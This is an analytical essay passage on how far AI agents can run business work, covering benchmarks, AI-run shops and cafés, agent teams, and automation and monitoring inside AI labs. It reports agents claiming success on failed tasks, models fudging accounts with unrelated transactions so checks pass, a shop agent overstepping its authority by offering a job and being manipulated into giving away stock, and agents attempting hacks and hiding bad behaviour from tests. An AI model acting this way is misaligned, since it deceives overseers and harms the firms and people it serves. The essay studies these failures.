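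Agents have been poor at checking their own work. Zapier looked at the failures of three earlier models and found that the agent had reported success in 72% to 91% of cases. A firm therefore can't rely on an agent's report to decide which tasks need another look. These figures don't measure how many mistakes agents catch overall, because the agents had presumably corrected the ones they noticed.

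An agent can fail a long task even when it gets much of the work right. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 43.2% of the intermediate checks but completed only 1.9% of the tasks. If a task had five independent checks and an agent had a 43.2% chance of passing each one, it would pass all five about 1.5% of the time.

In practice, mistakes are often not independent. In bookkeeping, for example, each month's accounts begin with the previous month's balances. In 2025 the accounting company Penrose had language models close a real company's books month after month. The best ones came close to an accountant's figures at first, but their errors carried over and grew. When the totals did not agree, some models used unrelated transactions to make up the difference. The accounts then passed the check but were still wrong, so a stricter model of the same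 kind would also have needed a stricter check.

Freelance projects are a broader test, because the client judges a finished product. In October 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, which covers 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as architectural drawings and product animations. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. That score is out of date. On AutomationBench, the best agents' scores rose from below 10% to above 40% in five months, and the agents of late 2026 would probably do much better on freelance projects too.

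An agent can correct a wrong exchange rate it put in a spreadsheet, but it can't take back a confidential offer it emailed to a competitor. A firm could save money by checking reversible steps lightly and requiring a careful review before irreversible ones.

### Shops run by AI

Running a business tests whether an agent can keep many small decisions consistent for months. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, ordered supplies and dealt with customers, while people restocked the fridge.

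The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, someone offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, but it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. After an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced that it would stop giving discounts, but it started giving them again within days.

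The agent lacked consistency and a willingness to refuse people. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too eager to please. Avoiding these mistakes would not have required deep reasoning, and the agent had shown plenty of breadth by finding suppliers for very unusual requests.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

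This is some of the best evidence that procedures can make up for a model's weaknesses, and it supports Metacritic Capital's view that routine should replace judgment where possible. However, Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures over the same period and can't say how much each contributed. A fairly capable model also still carried out the procedure each time, since researching the price of a novelty item takes some understanding.

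Another mistake would have been hard to prevent with a procedure. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and the agent was ready to agree until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. A shop's manual would be unlikely to cover this, so catching the mistake required a broad knowledge of the law or the sense to look it up. The agent also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, although hiring was not its decision to make and the pay was below California's minimum wage. A rule against hiring people would have prevented that offer.

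The agent also remained easy to manipulate. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal persuaded a version of it to give away all its inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Fewer customers would try to manipulate an agent running an ordinary shop, though many would try if it ran a bank.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run. Luna, an agent based on Claude, runs a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. It decides what to sell and at what price, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Early on, the shop had taken in only about $2,000. One of Andon Labs' founders thought the agent could do each task but might lack some strategic ability it needed to make a profit. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that the shop was still losing money in September, although its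 employees were satisfied.

In August, the AI store manager Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey (2026) adds in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that the case showed how agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. A weekly automated report on lateness would have solved both problems, so a simple procedure could have replaced memory and initiative in this case.

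Another agent, Mona, based on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. With a starting budget of $21,000, it set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff, arranged permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with suppliers. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, much of it on setting up (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

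The agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and tinned tomatoes for a menu that didn't use them. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the café had no sandwiches. An employee of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, because once an old order dropped out of it, the agent had no record of that order. Ordinary stock software, which businesses have had for decades, would have prevented most of this by following a very simple rule.

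The café also had too few customers, which better stock control would not fix. On most days in November it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café's revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). That cost would matter less in a busier café, since the agent's planning would be spread over more sales.

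These experiments have no comparison group, so nobody knows how a human manager would have done with the same premises and budget. Many new cafés run by people also lose money in their first year. Unlike a new shop, a large established firm already has customers, suppliers and working software. The shops are therefore better evidence about consistency and memory than about whether AI could make an airline profitable.

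### Teams of agents

A large automated firm would need thousands of agents to work together. Anthropic tried a very small version of this when it gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the two agents sometimes talked all night about "eternal transcendence", and the manager tripled refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

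Anthropic thought the manager might have done more harm than good, because it ran on the same model as Claudius, the agent it managed, and had the same weaknesses. Another agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise, helped the shop more. It had its own tools and a clearly separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

Shared weaknesses also make a second check less useful. Neither Claudius nor its manager saw anything wrong with the onion contract, for example. If two agents each catch 80% of mistakes independently, only 4% get past both. But if they run on the same model and miss the same mistakes, 20% get through, as many as with a single check.

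### Inside the AI companies

The companies that develop AI have gone furthest in automating their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions.

AI agents now do most of the coding. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday.

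Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Eliminating that wait by removing the remaining human steps would cut the sessions to about a fifth of their current length.

This looks more like Erdil and Barnett's picture than Metacritic Capital's, because frontier models run all day instead of only for special cases. But an AI company mainly does research, which produces few repeated cases, and it doesn't pay another company's profit margin when it uses its own models. An airline could be just as automated with far fewer agents.

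People review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for possible problems, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50. That means people read no more than about one transcript in a million. AI therefore does most of the checking, and the value of that checking depends on whether the monitors miss the same things as the agents.

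Pistillo and colleagues report that agents have tried to hack government websites and other companies, and warn that models are getting better at recognising tests and hiding bad behaviour. A more capable model might make fewer accounting errors but be harder to supervise, so switching to one would not necessarily solve the problem. Stricter limits on what an agent can access would help regardless of its intentions.

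Decision-making is the least automated part. Senior people still set the direction of research and approve steps such as releasing a model. Garicano would expect people to keep this authority. But they may also keep it because their judgment is still better, as we would expect if AI does worst on work whose results are hard to check.

The companies expect that in 2027 or 2028 agents will be able to develop their successors without human involvement. If agents' judgment surpasses that of senior researchers and the companies still require a person to approve each release, the better explanation will be that they want a person to have the final say. If they soon hand over those approvals too, that will suggest people kept them mainly because the models weren't good enough.
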